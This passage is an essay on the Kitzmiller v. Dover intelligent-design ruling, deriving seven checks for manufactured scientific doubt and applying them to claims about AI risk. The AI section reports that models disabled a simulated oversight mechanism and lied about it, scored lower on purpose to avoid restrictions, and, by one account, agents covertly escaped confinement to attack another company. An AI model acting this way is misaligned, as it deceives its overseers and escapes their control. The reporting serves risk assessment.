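Even if he had been right about the flagellum, he would have shown only that natural selection, as biologists understood it, could not have produced this structure. That would not have been evidence of a designer, because an unknown natural process might have produced it. Evidence against evolution is evidence for design only if there are exactly two possibilities, an assumption the judge in *McLean* had called a "contrived dualism". Minnich in effect conceded the point when he testified that irreducible complexity "is not a test of intelligent design; it's a test of evolution". Jones found the same dualism in the statement to pupils,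 who heard about the gaps in one theory and then about a single alternative.

Behe and Minnich also made a positive argument for design, which was that people infer a designer when they see parts that seem arranged for a purpose, and do so more confidently when there are more parts. Jones answered that people recognize design in human artefacts because they know that humans make such things and roughly how, but they know nothing comparable about a designer of living things. He added that artefacts, unlike animals, do not reproduce or evolve. Behe's only reply was that the inference still works in science fiction films. Neither Behe nor Minnich could say how many parts it takes to show design.

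Jones's remaining reason concerned what intelligent design's supporters said about evolution. Talk.Origins Archive's *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, a transcript of part of the trial, contains an example. *Of Pandas and People* notes that a certain insect protein differs about equally from the matching protein in a tuna, a turtle, a penguin and a human. The book says this contradicts Darwinism because it would predict a steadily growing distance from fish to amphibians, reptiles and mammals.

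Biologists describe evolution as a branching tree. Tuna, frogs and turtles share an ancestor whose line split from that of insects long ago. All three have therefore been separate from insects for equally long, and their differences from insects should be roughly equal. The result would be surprising if tuna had turned into frogs and frogs into turtles. Behe disputed how much anyone could conclude from such a simple diagram, but he agreed that the book had described evolutionary theory incorrectly.

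### What the experts agreed on

Jones found that every major scientific association that had taken a position said intelligent design was not science, and no expert witness in the six-week trial named one that endorsed it. The National Academy of Sciences, which experts on both sides called the most prestigious scientific association in the country, had rejected intelligent design as untestable. The school board's own experts conceded that it was at best "fringe science". Nobody rebutted Kenneth Miller's testimony that scientists overwhelmingly accept evolution.

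In February 2005, however, the board had mailed every household in Dover a newsletter that described intelligent design as a scientific theory "endorsed by a growing number of credible scientists". This is contested-consensus framing. The claim may have been literally true, since the number could be growing and still be very small.

The associations' agreement counts for more because supporters of intelligent design had produced no good research for them to ignore. Padian and Barbara Forrest, who had written a history of the movement, testified that searches of scientific databases had found no studies supporting intelligent design. Behe admitted that no advocate had published a peer-reviewed article that used experiments or calculations to give a detailed account of how any biological system was designed.

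Behe and Minnich offered one paper, by Behe and a colleague named Snoke, as support for intelligent design. The paper mentioned neither intelligent design nor irreducible complexity. Behe admitted that the work might support evolution if he assumed a realistic population size.

### The cross-examination of Michael Behe

On 19 October, Eric Rothschild, a lawyer for the parents, questioned Behe about the immune system. In *Darwin's Black Box* (1996), Behe had written that the scientific literature "has no answers" to the question of its origin. Rothschild began with eight articles that Kenneth Miller had already discussed. He then gave Behe a collection of 58 articles on the evolution of the immune system, the earliest from 1971, and a stack of books. By Jones's count, Behe saw 58 peer-reviewed publications, nine books and several textbook chapters.

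In the opinion, Jones writes that Behe insisted this evidence was not "good enough", but Behe's answer in the transcript was more careful. Rothschild used that phrase, and Behe rejected it. Behe called the eight articles "wonderful" but said that they dealt with a different question. He said that none of them explained in rigorous detail how the immune system could have arisen by random mutation and natural selection.

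That distinction is fair, since a biologist can show that two systems share an ancestor without showing what caused the changes between them. But when Rothschild asked whether he needed a step-by-step description, Behe said he would need an analysis "mutation by mutation", along with the size of the population, the advantage each mutation gave and any harm it did. Nobody is likely to recover all that for animals that lived hundreds of millions of years ago. Behe had not tried to work out any of it himself, because he was not confident that the immune system had evolved in this way and thought such a study "would not be fruitful".

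He had not read the books or the chapters either, though he strongly doubted that they answered his question. In his own literature search, he had looked for "random mutation" but not "transposition", the type of mutation that many of the articles discussed, in which a piece of DNA moves to a new position. He explained that the important word was "random", because a designer might also work through changes in DNA.

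Behe held his own theory to a much lower standard. When Rothschild asked whether intelligent design had explained how life began on Earth, Behe agreed that it offered no step-by-step pathway, but he still thought someone could make a strong case for design. He had written in his book that Darwinian molecular evolution "has not published, and so it should perish", yet nobody had published a peer-reviewed article arguing that the immune system was designed. Behe and Minnich had proposed testing intelligent design by growing a flagellum in the laboratory, but neither they nor anyone else had done so. Behe said he preferred to spend his time on more fruitful work.

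Jones concluded that the argument for intelligent design depended on "setting a scientifically unreasonable burden of proof" for evolution. The transcript supports that finding, although Jones summarized Behe's answer unfairly. Asking for more detail can be reasonable, but Behe's demand was not, because hardly any study could meet it and he applied it to evolution but not to intelligent design.

### Where the textbook came from

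The Foundation for Thought and Ethics, which published *Of Pandas and People*, had described itself in tax filings as a Christian organization. The parents' lawyers obtained drafts of the book from before and after *Edwards*, the 1987 decision in which the Supreme Court ruled against creation science. The early drafts defined creation as the abrupt beginning of various forms of life "through an intelligent agency", with fish already having fins and birds already having feathers. *Pandas* as published defined intelligent design the same way. Shortly after the ruling, the writers had replaced "creation" and related words, which had appeared about 150 times, with "intelligent design". Jones thought this was probably the strongest evidence that intelligent design was creationism under a new name.

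Behe told the court he would have written the definition differently. Rothschild then showed him a draft of a planned successor to the book, which used nearly the same sentence about fins and feathers to define "sudden emergence". Behe considered this an improvement because he saw sudden emergence as a separate idea. Rothschild said he hoped the new term would not lead to another trial in a couple of years.

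The parents also relied on a strategy paper known as the Wedge Document. It came from a centre within the Discovery Institute, a think tank that promotes intelligent design. Its writers wanted to "defeat scientific materialism" and to replace science as currently practised with "theistic and Christian science". They planned three phases:

1. scientific research, writing and publicity;
2. publicity and opinion-making, including seminars to build support among Christians;
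3. "cultural confrontation and renewal", with possible legal action if schools resisted teaching design.

By 2005 their ideas had reached a school and a courtroom, but the research was still missing.

The board's lawyers argued that Jones should ignore both the drafts and the Wedge Document, because the board members had not known about either. Jones answered that they were evidence of what intelligent design was, whether or not the board members had read them. That seems right, but it also means the Wedge Document could not prove that the Dover board acted in bad faith.

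The judge's history of the intelligent design movement closely follows the parents' filing, *Plaintiffs' Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2005), at times almost word for word. The documents and the admissions by the board's own experts are therefore better evidence than his wording.

### What the board wanted

The evidence about the board itself was more direct. At a retreat in January 2002, the superintendent noted that a new member, Alan Bonsell, listed creationism, the belief that God created living things in roughly their present form, as his first priority and school prayer as his second. Bonsell later became president of the board and put William Buckingham in charge of its curriculum committee. In June 2004, Buckingham complained at a public meeting that the standard biology textbook was "laced with Darwinism". A week later, he said at another meeting that someone had died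 on a cross 2,000 years ago, and asked whether anyone would take a stand for him.

In the months that followed, "intelligent design" replaced "creationism" in the board's proposals. Michael Baksa, the assistant superintendent, testified that as far as he knew at the time, the change only replaced one word with two. In August the board's lawyer warned that recent talk of putting religion back in the schools would strengthen a lawsuit against the board. Jones found no evidence that the board heeded the warning.

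Buckingham then collected $850 at his church to buy copies of *Of Pandas and People*. Bonsell passed the money to his father, who bought the books, and the school received sixty copies from an unnamed donor. When the parents' lawyers questioned Buckingham and Bonsell under oath about the donation in January 2005, neither disclosed the collection, and Jones found that both had lied.

The board made less dramatic changes to the statement for pupils, which Baksa had drafted. His draft called Darwin's theory the "dominant scientific theory", and the board deleted the phrase. The draft also said the theory had gaps "for which there is yet no evidence". The board deleted "yet", which made the gaps sound like permanent defects rather than unfinished work. A senior biology teacher suggested adding that a "significant amount of evidence" supported the theory. Baksa thought this was accurate but left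 it out because he expected the board to reject it. The deletions and the omission made the evidence for evolution look weaker than it was, without adding a false claim.

The board said it had changed the curriculum to improve science education and encourage critical thinking. Jones considered what school officials would do if they really had those aims, and found that Dover's board had done none of it:

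- It consulted no scientific materials, and it contacted no scientists or scientific organizations.
- It disregarded its own science teachers, who all opposed the change.
- The only outside advice it took was legal, from the Discovery Institute and the Thomas More Law Center, and Jones found that both had religious missions.

Most of the board members who voted for the change admitted that they did not know what intelligent design was, and one called it "intelligence design" throughout her testimony. They approved the change without discussing the concept. The board normally settled curriculum changes a year ahead, but this one took effect in the same school year.

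Jones concluded that the board's educational aims were a "sham" and a pretext for promoting religion. Bonsell and Buckingham had stated a religious aim in public and then lied about where the books came from. Several other members had simply trusted them. Ignorance and haste alone would not prove a hidden purpose, since school boards presumably approve many things their members barely understand.

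The policy's history did not fit those aims either. The board said the policy would improve pupils' science education, but pupils were already learning less about evolution before the board adopted it. In autumn 2003, a year before the vote, Bonsell had met the biology teachers to question how they taught evolution. Afterwards one stopped showing videos on the subject, and another dropped an exercise in which pupils made a timeline of how species had developed.

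### Teaching the controversy

Supporters of intelligent design also proposed, more modestly, that science classes teach the controversy over evolution but not intelligent design itself. Jones thought they were trying to avoid scientific scrutiny that their theory could not withstand, and he called the tactic "at best disingenuous, and at worst a canard". A teacher can present a controversy just by saying that people disagree, without stating a theory whose evidence pupils could ask about.

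Jones assumed, for the sake of argument, that hearing about intelligent design would encourage critical thinking, but he still held that intelligent design did not belong in a science curriculum. In 2008 he told Gitschier that the trial had discredited intelligent design and that he expected campaigners to talk about the alleged flaws and gaps in evolution next.

His order applied only to Dover. He barred the district from keeping the policy and from requiring teachers to disparage evolution or refer to intelligent design. Courts outside Pennsylvania did not have to follow the ruling, though he told Gitschier that officials in Ohio had dropped a similar plan because they found the ruling persuasive.

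The US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania ruled on whether intelligent design is science, but took no position on whether it is true. Jones acknowledged that Darwin's theory is imperfect and cannot yet explain everything. He found that members of the school board had lied, but he did not question that many leading advocates of intelligent design "have bona fide and deeply held beliefs", and he did not object to people continuing to study and debate it.

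## Seven checks drawn from the ruling, and their limits

Jones had to decide whether one school district had promoted religion, so he did not need to write a general test for manufactured doubt. But most of the facts he relied on answer questions that anyone can ask about a claim that the science is unsettled. The table restates those questions as seven checks. They are a reconstruction, since Jones's opinion contains no such list.

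| Check | Question | Answer in Dover |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert standing | Do the relevant experts treat the matter as open? | No. Every major scientific association that had taken a position said intelligent design was not science. |
| 2. Accurate description | Does the speaker describe the state of the field accurately? | No. The board cut the words "dominant scientific theory" from its statement on evolution. |
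| 3. Research | Do those who assert a dispute do research that could settle it? | No. Behe could name no peer-reviewed study that showed design. |
| 4. Standard of proof | Could any obtainable evidence satisfy them? | Hardly any. Behe wanted an account "mutation by mutation". |
| 5. False alternative | Does the speaker count a gap in one view as proof of another? | Yes. The case for design consisted mainly of objections to evolution. |
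| 6. Origin | Do the argument's history or its sponsors' papers show another aim? | Yes. The textbook's writers had replaced "creation" with "intelligent design". |
| 7. Conduct | Did the speaker take the steps that the stated aim calls for? | No. The board wanted better science teaching but consulted no scientists. |

A claim fails the false alternative check or the origin check if the answer is yes, and any of the others if the answer is no.

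### How to apply them

The expert standing check comes first because, if experts are divided, a person who says so is right, even if the claim fails every other check. This check is often quick. Jones remarked that the Dover board could have learned what the National Academy of Sciences or the science teachers' associations thought of intelligent design by glancing at their websites.

A long list of doubters does not show that experts are divided. DeWolf (2009), a law professor associated with the Discovery Institute, argues in *The "Teach the Controversy" Controversy* that the dispute over evolution is real. He cites more than 700 scientists who signed a statement doubting that random mutation and natural selection can account for the complexity of life. But anyone with a doctorate in a natural science could sign, including chemists, and the statement does not mention intelligent design.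 DeWolf also argues that biologists concede a genuine controversy whenever they try to refute intelligent design. By that reasoning, correcting any false claim would make it respectable. Biologists may answer a claim simply because much of the public believes it, and DeWolf himself writes that people in politics question Darwin's theory more widely than scientists do.

A claim can point out a real gap and still pass the accurate description check. Jones objected that *Of Pandas and People* also misdescribed what biologists already knew. For example, it claimed that evolution cannot account for new genetic information, and Kenneth Miller answered with more than three dozen peer-reviewed publications showing how evolution does so.

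Many honest people would fail the research check as individuals, since a legislator or reporter who calls a question open isn't expected to run experiments. The check is fairer when applied to a movement or an industry that has had the time and money to investigate.

For the standard of proof check, it helps to ask what result would change the speaker's mind and whether anyone could obtain it. Naming a test is not enough. Behe conceded that the flagellum experiment he and Minnich had proposed could not approximate real-world conditions, and Minnich admitted that it would test evolution rather than design.

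The false alternative in Dover was easy to see. Alan Bonsell, the board's president, told a public meeting that creationism and evolution were the only two theories schools could possibly teach. Either side in a debate about regulation can make the same mistake. A company may argue that a model is safe because nobody has shown it to be dangerous, and a campaigner may argue the reverse.

For the conduct check, Jones compared what the board did with what it normally did. The board usually put an item on a planning meeting's agenda before voting on it at a later meeting, but this change first appeared at a meeting held for votes. Defence witnesses offered an innocent explanation, that the board had debated the issue for six months and was about to lose two members who had taken part. Jones checked the record and found no public meeting in those months at which the board had discussed intelligent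 design, though it had discussed creationism. An outsider who finds odd conduct should also look for an innocent explanation and check it against the record.

### What does not carry over from the trial

People who argue about AI risk do not appeal to supernatural causes, so Jones's first reason for rejecting intelligent design has no use there.

The constitutional setting does not carry over either. In Dover, the board's religious purpose was itself a violation of the First Amendment. A company that opposes a safety bill to protect its profits breaks no comparable rule, and the same amendment protects its right to petition the government. A legislator who learns that the company's doubts are politicized has a reason to examine them more closely, but she still has to decide whether the bill is good.

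The greatest loss outside court is the power to compel evidence. Jones heard 33 witnesses (Irons, 2007, *Disaster in Dover*), and the parents' lawyers could demand drafts of a textbook and question board members under oath. Someone reading a company's comments on a bill can do neither. This matters most for the origin and conduct checks. Much of the other evidence in Dover was public before the trial, including the scientific associations' positions and the statement to pupils. The Wedge Document had circulated since 1999.

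Passing the origin check also means little without that power. Companies rarely publish memos that would embarrass them, so an outsider will usually find nothing even if such memos exist.

Even a trial doesn't test every claim fully. The publisher of *Of Pandas and People* asked to join the case to defend its book, but Jones refused. Kevin Padian was the only expert witness who knew about fossils, so no equally qualified witness answered him.

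### Objections to defining science

Philosophers had criticized this kind of ruling long before Dover. In *McLean v. Arkansas* (1982), Judge William Overton listed five essential characteristics of science, including testable claims and tentative conclusions. The philosopher Larry Laudan called this a "false stereotype" of how science works. He argued that creationists make many testable claims, and that the right complaint is that scientists have tested those claims and found them false. He added that people are tentative, not theories.

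The philosopher Graham Oppy sets out these criticisms in *Creationism on Trial* and accepts most of them, but he thinks Laudan misread the judge. Overton had dismissed the plainly testable claim that humans and apes have separate ancestry. Oppy concludes that by "not science" Overton meant "not good science", and on that reading Overton's argument holds up.

Monton (2006), in *Is Intelligent Design Science?*, similarly considers Judge Jones's criteria flawed, especially the bar on supernatural causes. He thinks the way to refute intelligent design is to show that the evidence for design is missing. Pennock (2011), who had testified for the parents, replies that Jones needed only a rough distinction between science and religion. He also argues that scientists do limit themselves to natural causes, and that even Laudan tacitly assumes this.

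The checks test whether someone is describing the state of a field honestly, not whether a claim is scientific, so they do not depend on who is right. A claim could fail all seven and still be true, just as Jones allowed that intelligent design might be true. Monton's advice is also useful in debates about AI, because someone who calls a forecast about future AI systems unscientific has not yet addressed the evidence for it.

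### Objections to judges deciding scientific questions

DeWolf, West and Luskin, who were all affiliated with the Discovery Institute, argue in *Intelligent Design Will Survive Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2007) that Jones should not have ruled on whether intelligent design is science. They point out that the board's religious motives were enough to decide the case, and that the Supreme Court traditionally avoids deciding more than a case requires. In their view, one trial judge should not presume to settle a contested scientific issue for all other courts. By their count, Jones also took 90.9% of his section on that question almost word for word from the parents' lawyers.

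Courts sort things into categories all the time, according to *Prof. DeWolf's Critique of Kitzmiller* (2005), a Panda's Thumb blog post that answers an earlier version of this complaint. In 1929, for example, an Iowa court had to decide whether a radio was a "musical instrument".

That reply is not quite enough. Wexler (2006), in *Kitzmiller and the "Is It Science?" Question*, observes that judges normally interpret words in legal texts, and no legal text in the Dover case used the word "science". Wexler, a law professor who had opposed teaching intelligent design for nearly a decade, thought the opinion about 95% correct and had no interest in weakening it. He worried that lawyers would exploit a judge's definition of science. A school district could argue, for instance, that a recent worldwide flood is a natural explanation of the earth's geology and therefore meets Jones's criteria.

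Irons, a political scientist and lawyer, thinks Jones had to decide whether intelligent design was science. If it were a legitimate scientific theory, it might belong in biology class, and the board members' religious motives would be irrelevant. First Things' *Darwin in Dover, PA* supports him. Its writer disagrees with many of the Supreme Court's decisions on religion but thinks they required Jones to determine whether intelligent design was religion or science.

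Deciding whether something is science does not settle whether it promotes religion. As Wexler points out, some studies suggest that people who pray recover from illness faster, but even if those studies count as science, a public school still may not lead its pupils in prayer.

Wexler nevertheless thinks Jones was right to stress that intelligent design had made no headway in peer-reviewed journals and that practising scientists rejected it. These facts make it implausible that schools needed to teach intelligent design to inform pupils of a serious scientific controversy. The checks rely only on facts like these, and a reader who applies them is not issuing a binding order.

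DeWolf and colleagues make a stronger argument when they accuse Jones of treating the school board and the intelligent design movement as one. The Discovery Institute publicly opposed the Dover policy twelve days before the vote. Anyone applying the origin check should therefore look at the speaker's own sponsors and sources, not at everyone who makes a similar argument.

DeWolf and colleagues also dispute what the textbook drafts show. In a draft from before the 1987 Supreme Court ruling against creation science, the textbook's writers said that science cannot tell whether the intelligence behind life is natural or supernatural. DeWolf and colleagues infer that by "creation" the writers did not mean the religious doctrine that the Court rejected. They may be right about what the word meant, but that does not explain why the writers replaced it shortly after the ruling and kept the same definition.

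### Motive does not refute an argument

One can also object, correctly, that a bad motive does not make an argument wrong. Irons gives the example of legislators who sponsor a civil rights law because they believe discrimination is a sin. Their reason is religious, but the law is still secular. Similarly, a drafting error in a bill is still an error even if the company that points it out would lose money under the bill.

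A speaker's motives are a good reason to distrust a summary that people have to accept unchecked, as the policymakers did in the simulation of selective reporting. Once someone has checked the summary against the full evidence, those motives no longer matter much, so the origin and conduct checks come last.

### What *Kennedy v. Bremerton* changed

In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for a football coach whom a school district in Washington State had disciplined for praying on the field after games. The majority said the Court had long ago abandoned the two tests Jones had used, the Lemon test and the endorsement test. It said judges should instead interpret the ban on establishing religion by "reference to historical practices and understandings".

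The Court did not overrule its 1987 decision against creation science, but that decision also rested on the Lemon test. A judge hearing the Dover case today would have to reason differently, and the result would be harder to predict.

The factual checks do not depend on either legal test. Jones used the tests to decide what followed from the facts, such as whether a religious purpose made the policy unconstitutional. He did not need them to determine whether anyone had published research on intelligent design or whether the board had cut a phrase from a statement.

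Of the seven checks, the conduct check draws most on the Lemon test, which required Jones to decide whether the board's stated purpose was sincere. But judges also compare stated reasons with conduct in cases that have nothing to do with religion. In 2019, for example, the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match the record of how officials had made the decision.

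### How the checks differ from the *Daubert* standard

US federal courts already have a method for judging scientific testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed a drug for nausea in pregnancy for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court held that before an expert may testify, the judge must find the testimony relevant and reliable. It suggested several things to consider:

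- whether anyone can test the theory, and has done so;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it;
- how often the method gives wrong results;
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

The considerations about testing and publication resemble the research check, and general acceptance resembles the expert standing check. When the case went back to an appeals court, the judges added a question much like the origin check, asking whether the experts had done their research independently or had developed their opinions in order to testify.

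However, a *Daubert* judge examines an expert's methods, while the checks concern claims about a whole field. The consequences also differ. In a lawsuit, the side that offers the expert must show that the testimony is reliable and may lose the case if it cannot. A legislature that adopted the same rule would treat every risk not yet demonstrated as if it did not exist. Unlike a court, a legislature can respond to weak evidence by requiring companies to collect more.

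Honest experts can also fail the *Daubert* standard. The philosopher Susan Haack writes in *An Epistemologist in the Bramble-Bush* that many scientific claims spend time in a "large grey area" where the evidence gives them some support but not a lot. Competent scientists may then disagree, or agree that they do not know. A lobbyist may be right that the evidence for some AI risk would be inadmissible in court, but this does not show that the people warning about the risk are exaggerating.

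### Combining the checks

No single check proves much, because honest people sometimes fail each of them. Several failures together can be strong evidence, but only if they rest on different facts. The arithmetic below shows this with hypothetical numbers, because nobody has measured how often honest and manufactured claims fail each check.

Take a question on which experts largely agree, and suppose that someone calls it unsettled. This could be an honest mistake or part of a manufactured controversy. Suppose the two are equally likely at first, so the odds are 1 to 1, and that a manufactured claim is twice as likely as an honest one to fail each of two checks. If the checks are independent, each failure doubles the odds:

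1 × 2 × 2 = 4, or 4 to 1 that the claim is manufactured.

That is a probability of 80%. If both failures rest on the same fact, the second adds no evidence, and the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%.

For example, suppose there are 100 manufactured claims and 100 honest ones, and that 60% of the manufactured claims fail each check, compared with 30% of the honest ones.

| | Manufactured claims | Honest claims | Odds |
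|---|---|---|---|
| Fail one check | 60 | 30 | 2 to 1 |
| Fail two independent checks | 36 | 9 | 4 to 1 |
| Fail two checks that rest on the same fact | 60 | 30 | 2 to 1 |

In practice, checks often overlap partly. Suppose 80% of the manufactured claims that failed one check also fail another, as do 60% of the honest ones. Then 48 manufactured claims and 18 honest ones fail both, so the odds that a claim failing both is manufactured are about 2.7 to 1.

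A reader applying these checks can count the same evidence twice. In Dover, the board deleted "yet" from the sentence about gaps in Darwin's theory. This made the description of the field less accurate, and the board also behaved unlike one that wanted better science teaching. The deletion counts against the board on two checks, but it is one piece of evidence. Writing down the fact behind each failure and counting each fact once helps prevent double counting.

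The starting odds matter as much as the checks. If only one in ten such claims is manufactured, the odds start at 1 to 9, and two independent failures, each doubling the odds, raise them to 4 to 9, or 31%. An internal plan to create doubt, like the 1969 tobacco memo, would raise the odds by much more than a doubling, because honest doubters have little reason to write one.

The checks a claim passes count as well. With the same figures, 40% of manufactured claims and 70% of honest ones pass each check, so every pass multiplies the odds by 4/7. Suppose a claim fails two of the six checks that remain after expert standing and passes the other four, and suppose all six are independent. From even odds, the result is

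2 × 2 × (4/7)^4 ≈ 0.43,

which is a probability of about 30%. An accuser who mentioned only the two failures would make it look like 80%.

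## First step: find out what experts agree on about AI risk

The statement that AI risk science is unresolved contains at least six claims, and experts agree on some of them far more than on others:

1. AI models show specific unwanted behaviour in tests.
2. Models help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.
3. Current safeguards are unreliable.
4. People could lose control of AI systems.
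5. The probability of such a disaster is some particular number.
6. A given rule would help.

The results of the first two checks, expert standing and accurate description, can differ from claim to claim. If a witness tells a committee that the science is unsettled, the most useful reply is to ask which claim she means.

### Where to look for agreement

Two recent documents come closest to an expert view of the whole subject: the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, and the *Singapore Consensus*, published in July. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and sat on the steering committee of the second.

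The Safety Report is more thorough about evidence. Bengio and colleagues had an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and their reviewers included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bengio, who chaired the report, is worried about AI. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he says that a number of concerns were "only theoretical until this year". A sceptic might suspect that his worries influenced the report's conclusions.

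However, the senior advisers included Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the best-known survey on AI and human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology. Advisers did not have to endorse the text, which carries a disclaimer that it may not represent any adviser's views. But because these two were involved, the writers are less likely to have overlooked the doubters' arguments.

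The Singapore document sets research priorities and describes the evidence only briefly. Its descriptions are most useful where things have changed since December 2025, the cut-off for evidence in the Safety Report.

The table grades each claim using these two documents, except the claim about probability, which depends on surveys. It grades cyberattacks and biological weapons separately. A claim counts as agreed if the contributors state it as fact and mention no experts who reject it. It counts as partly agreed if experts accept part of it but differ over the rest, and as disputed if they give incompatible answers. Neither document contains these grades, and a careful reader might grade one or two claims a step higher or lower.

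| Claim | Grade | What experts accept | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models show unwanted behaviour in tests | Agreed | Models have produced false statements, exploited loopholes in tests and recognised that they were in a test. | What this implies for more capable models |
| Models help with cyberattacks | Agreed | Criminals and state-linked groups use them in real operations. | How much harm they add, and whether attackers or defenders gain more |
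| Models help with biological weapons | Partly agreed | Models give expert-level advice on some laboratory problems. | Whether a novice could build a weapon with that advice |
| Safeguards are unreliable | Agreed | Users can get around them. | Whether current research will solve this as models improve |
| People could lose control of AI | Partly agreed | The possibility deserves research. | Whether it is plausible |
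| The probability is some number | Disputed | Estimates are very uncertain. | The number |
| A given rule would help | Disputed | Better technical methods will not be enough. | Which rules would work, and at what cost |

### Unwanted behaviour in tests

The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues describes an experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on a test after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

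Some unwanted behaviour looks more like a simple mistake. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to where it used to be.

The meaning of such results is still an open question. An instruction to succeed at all costs encourages misbehavior, and the Safety Report added that models did not behave this way consistently in ordinary use. When they did, they usually failed in basic ways or somebody noticed.

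A witness who now says that models misbehave only in contrived experiments is giving a summary that was fair a year ago but is out of date. By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues were calling such behaviour "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" in the Singapore Consensus. That same month, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*, AI agents at OpenAI that were supposed to be confined to a secure internal environment cooperated covertly and attacked another company.

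### Help with cyberattacks and biological weapons

Some of the evidence on cyberattacks comes from real attacks. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI developer's November 2025 report that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in a break-in. They think AI very likely contributed to a recent rise in phishing and deepfakes, but played only a secondary part in the rise in stolen data and passwords.

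Defenders can use the same abilities. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, reports that new models abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1000%, to more than eleven times the previous number. That figure doesn't measure harm, because a company can repair a flaw once it knows about it. Experts cannot tell whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, but it is wrong to claim that they doubt whether it helps attackers at all.

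The evidence is less direct for biological weapons. According to the Safety Report, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Some experts reply that a novice would still have to get equipment and regulated materials and then do difficult work by hand.

An uplift study, which compares how well people do when given an AI model with how well others do with only the internet, could help settle this. But running such a study on a real weapon might break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. They then have to argue that the result carries over to real weapons. The biologist who tells a committee that her results may not carry over to a laboratory is therefore describing the field accurately.

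### Safeguards

Bengio and colleagues found that attacks on safeguards have become harder, but that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and developers cannot recall these models once they are released. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable ones. If that gap holds, an ability that only a few companies can offer today, with safeguards, will be available without them within about a year.

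Existing safeguards are unreliable but still useful. The Singapore Consensus also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and it criticizes developers for not always using them. A campaigner who says that no safeguard works misdescribes the field as much as a company that says its safeguards have solved the problem.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for it: the systems would have to be able to undermine human control, they would have to tend to use that ability, and people would have to deploy them where they could do serious damage.

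Experts disagree about whether all three conditions will ever be met. Some think even human extinction is plausible. Others think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring them will notice dangerous behaviour in time. The writers judged that the systems of late 2025 were not capable enough, but were improving in relevant ways.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. On existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or its future, they found 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic ones and 16 neutral ones.

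Optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what would cause what, but rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun, for example, thinks people can manage the risks as they develop AI step by step, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but they differ over how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

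Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the finding fits the grades in the table, since experts agree most about what models already do and least about what will happen later.

### Whether a rule would help

The Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, and Bengio and colleagues say the Singapore Consensus is "not a policy document". Its contributors do agree that better methods are not enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". That is a criticism of relying entirely on voluntary effort, but it doesn't favour any particular bill.

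AI researchers probably can't settle this question on their own. They may know how a model fails without knowing what an audit costs or whether a regulator could understand one. How much evidence a law needs is a separate dispute, and it depends partly on values.

### What the surveys asked

People who want a number for the risk usually turn to surveys. A survey can show more than a public petition, which only people who agree will sign, but its results depend heavily on who answers and what they are asked.

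The most quoted survey is by AI Impacts, a research group. In autumn 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. Respondents randomly received one of three versions of a question about extinction, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics. In the version quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), 1,321 people estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

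Researchers at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. In February 2026, organisers of a meeting on existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. A few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts.

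| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 published AI researchers, 2023 | How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 3,718 AI researchers in the UCL survey | What worries you most about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | How likely is human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100? | Median 25%, mean 34% |
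| A panel of AI experts, May–June 2026 | How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of people within five years? | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is the ordinary average. If five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%, the same as in the AI Impacts survey. Only one of the five answered 5%, so "Experts say 5%" would describe the group poorly.

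Headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, but the survey question also covered disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of respondents' estimates.

The 59 leaders gave much higher estimates, which is unsurprising for people who work on existential risk. The question they answered did not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking largely of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. They have studied the subject closely, so it would be odd to ignore them, but a campaigner who quotes their median as the view of "AI experts" fails the accurate description check.

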